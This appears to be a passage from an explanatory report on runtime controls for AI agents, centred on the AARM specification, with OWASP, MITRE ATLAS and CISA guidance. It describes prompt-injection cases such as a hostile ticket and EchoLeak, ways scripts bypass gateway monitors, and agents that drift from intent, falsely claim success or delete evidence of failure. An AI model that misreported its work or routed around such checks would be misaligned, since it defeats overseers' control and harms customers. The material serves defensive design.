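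### How AARM handles an action

AARM began in February as a paper, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026). Errico sets out what the checking software must do and leaves the choice of technology to whoever builds it. Errico assumes that an attacker may already control the model or the harness, so the check can't depend on either working as intended.

Suppose customer 104's hostile ticket has led the support agent to look up customer 102, and the agent tries to send a reply. An AARM system intercepts the reply and gathers the session's context, including the original request, earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. It then evaluates the reply against the company's policy and that context, and enforces a decision. It records the action, context, decision and outcome in a signed receipt.

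The context grows with every action. Errico writes this as C(n) = C(n−1) ∪ {a(n), o(n), δ(n)}. After the nth action, the software adds three things to the previous context (C): the action itself (a), whatever it returned (o), and any facts worked out from them (δ), such as which accounts the agent has touched. Policy decisions always depend on both the action and its context. If the software can't classify a piece of data, it must treat that data as highly sensitive.

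The system has five options: allow the action, deny it, modify it (by removing a phone number, for example), ask a person, or defer the action until more information arrives. Errico sorts the harder cases into four categories, shown here with examples for the support agent.

| Category | Default policy | What the context shows | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always refuse | Ignored | Deny | Deleting the customer table |
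| Context-dependent deny | Allow | A conflict with the request | Deny | Emailing an outsider after reading private records |
| Context-dependent allow | Refuse | A clear match with the request | Allow or ask a person | Deleting test records that a manager asked it to delete |
| Context-dependent defer | Either | Too little information, or conflicting signs | Defer | Replacing the billing key at an unusual time |

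When the context raises no concern, the default policy applies.

### Can software judge what the user wanted?

Three of the four categories depend on comparing an action with the user's intent. Errico wants this comparison to catch agents that drift from that intent without any attacker. In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent reasonably looks up the client and searches the client's emails. It then notices a mention of competitors' prices, looks into those, and ends up reading confidential strategy documents, with a plausible reason for each step.

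The software can optionally measure drift by turning the request and the action into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculating d = 1 − cosine(request, action). A larger d means the action has moved further from the request. Errico recommends tracking total drift over a session but gives no standard threshold, so each company would have to find its own by testing. The measure would probably do little to catch mistaken refunds, because a refund to the wrong customer may differ from the correct one by a single number.

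Errico largely accepts that software can't reliably infer intent, and leaves open whether some attacks will always be "semantically indistinguishable from legitimate operations". To handle this uncertainty, AARM requires the system to defer an action when a rule depends on information not yet available in the session, when equally important rules conflict, or when the system's confidence score (if it uses one) falls too low. Any action that depends on a deferred one must wait too. If nothing resolves the uncertainty in time, the system denies the action by default, and it must never allow the action just because time ran out.

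Deferral works well when information is missing, because software can detect that without guessing. It helps much less when the software reaches a wrong conclusion with high confidence. Claude Code's classifier made this kind of mistake when it identified a danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Deferral also creates more work for people, who already approve most of what they see, and Errico lists approval fatigue as an unsolved problem.

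The support agent has a further difficulty because its original request is the customer's ticket. If customer 104 asks for customer 102's phone number, a reply containing the number matches the request. AARM's rules on sensitive data could still block the reply, but AARM requires labels for how sensitive data is, such as "personal information", and a customer's own phone number would have the same label. To block customer 102's number while letting customer 104 see their own, the company would need labels that also record whose data it is, as Costa and colleagues' system does.

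### Four architectures and nine requirements

Errico describes four ways to build an AARM system. Three of them, a gateway, a library in the agent's software and a monitor in the kernel, correspond to positions covered earlier. The fourth, vendor integration, is for agents that run entirely on another company's computers, where the customer controls neither the network nor the code. Before each tool call, the vendor has to send the details to the customer's policy service and wait for a decision. The customer has to trust the vendor to do this for every call.

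The library is an odd fit with Errico's own assumptions because it runs inside the harness, which the specification treats as possibly compromised. Errico acknowledges the higher risk of bypass but values the library's access to the original request and the agent's reasoning. A kernel monitor is the hardest of the four to bypass but can't judge intent, so Errico says a vendor must not claim conformance with a kernel monitor alone.

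A system that meets the first six requirements below qualifies as AARM Core, and one that meets all nine qualifies as AARM Extended.

| Requirement | What the system does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Intercepts actions before they run | Must |
| R2 | Keeps track of the session's context | Must |
| R3 | Checks both policy and the user's intent | Must |
| R4 | Supports all five decisions | Must |
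| R5 | Signs a receipt for every action | Must |
| R6 | Links each action to a user, service account, agent and session | Must |
| R7 | Measures drift from the original request | Should |
| R8 | Sends records to the company's security monitoring | Should |
| R9 | Limits credentials to what each action needs | Should |

R9 should rank higher. The Core requirements allow a system to keep using a credential with full control of an account, like the one at PocketOS, as long as the system intercepts the agent's actions. If a script finds that credential and bypasses the interception, no other Core requirement limits the damage.

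Some requirements also conflict with the descriptions of the architectures. R1 forbids any mode that skips the policy check when something fails, but the library, as described, lets a company choose to fail open. The paper also rates a gateway as able to conform on its own, although it lists shell commands, direct web requests and raw database connections among the things a gateway doesn't cover. Both statements can be true only if the agent has no such channels. The test for R1 wouldn't settle this, because it checks only that a forbidden action doesn't run when submitted, not whether another route could produce the same effect.

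### Who maintains AARM, and has anyone tested it?

The compliance company Vanta donated AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* now develops it, with Errico as one of four co-chairs. The current version is 1.0, according to the specification's web edition, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026). Version 2.0 is still in planning and should add requirements for groups of agents and long-running tasks. The alliance's draft *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, which was open for comment until July, fits AARM into a broader ten-layer design for governing agents.

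The web edition is stricter than the paper on some points. It requires a conforming system to address all 11 kinds of threat on its list, including poisoned memory and attacks that spread between agents, whereas the paper states that AARM only partly addresses several of these.

To claim conformance, a company must run its product with real agents, complete a set of tests and send the evidence to the working group for review. Airia (2026), which sells a gateway for AI systems, announced in August that it had passed and described its enforcement as "independently verified". According to the announcement, conformance certifies that the gateway intercepts every action an agent starts. A buyer should ask how the reviewers tested a script that contacts a service directly, since Toyoda and colleagues found that gateways cover few of an agent's possible routes.

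A conformance review also doesn't measure how many attacks a product stops or how much ordinary work it blocks. Errico's paper reports no experiments, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of AARM as a whole. The tests of Argus, Flowsh and similar systems provide some evidence about parts of the approach.

### What a system call guarantees that a tool call doesn't

AARM is meant to intercept every action, much as an operating system does with ordinary programs. A program must make a system call to open a file. Steinder and Franke describe system calls as the only legal way to reach the kernel, with a fixed format and documented effects. Security software can therefore analyse a program's calls in advance and forbid whole types of them.

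A tool call offers much weaker guarantees than a program's call to the kernel. The model picks a tool by interpreting a plain-language description, which may omit some of the tool's effects. In Steinder and Franke's example, an agent reads "clean up old records" as permission for a mass deletion and calls the deletion tool with a pattern that matches everything. The call is valid, and its format doesn't mark the deletion as permanent. An agent with a shell can also bypass the tool altogether, while a program has no comparable way around the kernel.

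Operating systems also rely on programs to report accurately whether they succeeded. Steinder and Franke point out that agents can't be relied on to do this, because they may claim a success that didn't happen or delete evidence of a failure. Replaying a failed run may not reveal the cause, because the model can act differently on the same input.

They propose that the platform sort tool calls into three groups: those it can reverse, those it can compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. A call in the last group would need extra authority. The support agent, for example, might be free to correct an address but need approval before it sends a message.

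The comparison slightly overstates the protection that system calls provide. The kernel's guarantees apply only within the machine, so they don't cover a refund at the billing company. The kernel also allowed Hardy's compiler to overwrite the billing file, because the system call was valid.

Steinder and Franke are also more cautious than Errico about judging behaviour. They rate work on agent identity as achievable fairly soon by extending existing tools. They put behavioural rules written in ordinary language in their hardest category, which needs new theory, because no formal policy language yet exists that software could evaluate reliably. AARM already makes checking intent a core requirement. A company can build such a check, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, but it won't be as dependable as a file permission.

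### What OWASP and MITRE catalogue

OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025) draws on more than 100 experts and remains its current list for agents. In its launch post, OWASP links several entries to real incidents. For example, it links "Agent Goal Hijack" to EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a tool for stealing data.

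The list includes harm that involves no attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse can result from ambiguous prompts or excessive privileges as well as from hostile input. The security company Aikido describes the entry on unexpected code execution as covering shell commands, scripts, database migrations, templates and the loading of saved objects. The LangChain and Semantic Kernel flaws would therefore fall under the same entry as a dangerous shell command.

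OWASP has also taken on an enforcement project, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. It defines hooks, which are places in an agent platform where outside software can apply a policy, and aims to let companies reuse the same policy across frameworks. AARM's vendor integration needs hooks like these, and Errico lists the lack of a standard for them as an open problem. A reusable policy would still need accurate information at each hook, as Shaw's tests showed.

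MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a knowledge base of how attackers target AI systems and how defenders can respond. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records new techniques for attacking agents, such as taking credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through its tools. Zenity, a security company that worked on the additions, explains that an attacker can put sensitive information in the arguments of a legitimate-looking tool call. For example, a support reply could contain another customer's phone number.

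Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, but only a little over ten mitigations. The project also added more than 20 case studies, and MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. The support company could use ATLAS to plan security tests or to label what it finds in its logs. ATLAS is less useful for mistakes an agent makes without being attacked, as happened at PocketOS and SaaStr, because it describes what adversaries do.

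### What the security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. Its partners were the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, quotes the guidance's main instruction, which is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

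That advice concerns the effects of an agent's actions, so it applies to every channel. It supports measures such as staged file changes, backups the agent can't delete and narrowly scoped refund tokens. TinyFish's summary, that it means designing for recovery instead of correctness, goes too far because the guidance also recommends containment and some mistakes can't be reversed, such as sending a phone number to the wrong person.

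None of these documents is a law. OWASP's list and MITRE's catalogue are reference material, and the joint guidance is written as what organisations "should" do. NIST's project on agent identity is meant to produce a practice guide, which would also be advisory. AARM's "must" requirements apply only to systems that claim to conform. A company can make any of these documents binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and Errico encourages customers to do this with AARM. If the support company does, its contract should list the channels the product has to cover, since a general promise of conformance could leave out the shell.

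### Coverage by channel

AARM's paper describes its architectures in enough detail to compare them channel by channel. In the table, "explicit" means the paper names the channel, or the operations it relies on, as covered. "Partial" means only general wording includes the channel, or the check receives only some of the relevant details. "None" means the paper excludes the channel or offers no way to cover it. OWASP organises its list by risk, so the last column gives the entry that seems closest to each channel's main danger.

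| Channel | AARM gateway | AARM library | AARM kernel monitor | Closest OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | None | Explicit | Explicit | Unexpected code execution |
| SDK or direct web request | None | Explicit | Partial | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Direct database connection | None | Explicit | Partial | Tool misuse |
| Framework tool inside the harness | None | Explicit | Partial | Unexpected code execution |
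| Tool server | Explicit | Partial | Partial | Supply-chain vulnerabilities |
| Screen | None | Partial | Partial | Tool misuse |

Vendor integration has no column because its coverage depends on the hooks each vendor provides.

The library has the best coverage in theory, but it covers only code that someone has connected to it. The screen has the weakest coverage because none of the architecture descriptions mentions it.

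Errico recommends combining the architectures, for example by using a library or gateway as the main check and a kernel monitor as a backstop. Where a company controls neither the agent nor its platform, Errico suggests placing checks on the services the agent calls. The support company could enforce its $50 refund limit this way.

### Why it is hard to know which controls to combine

Layering makes sense, but there is little evidence on how much protection each layer adds. Rashidi found that researchers rarely compare isolation, such as sandboxes, with access control, which limits what an agent is allowed to do. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of the 11 compares its method with one from the other group on a shared benchmark.

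Their results are therefore hard to compare. Rashidi describes an access-control system, the Open Agent Passport, that cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, and a sandbox that intercepted every high-risk command in its own tests. Each team chose its own attacks, so the support company can't tell from these figures which system would protect it better, or whether using both would stop attacks that one would miss.

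Some other studies compare different kinds of control. Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with several sandboxes on the same tasks, and Kashyap and colleagues compared Argus with CaMeL. These tests come closer to what Rashidi asks for, but they don't show how well two of these systems work together.

Rashidi found a similar divide between the researchers who build defences and those who measure failures. For example, none of the papers on isolation or access control tested its own defence against the techniques that had bypassed most real lists of forbidden commands. Researchers also study changed web pages and changed tool descriptions as separate problems, although in both cases software checks something once and keeps relying on the result after it is out of date. Checking again just before use could help with both.

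Every enforcement method in the survey also assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy. AARM has the same gap, because it lists the policy and the process of writing it as things a company has to trust. If someone at the support company types $5,000 instead of $50 as the refund limit, an AARM system will enforce the wrong limit and sign an accurate receipt for every refund it allows.
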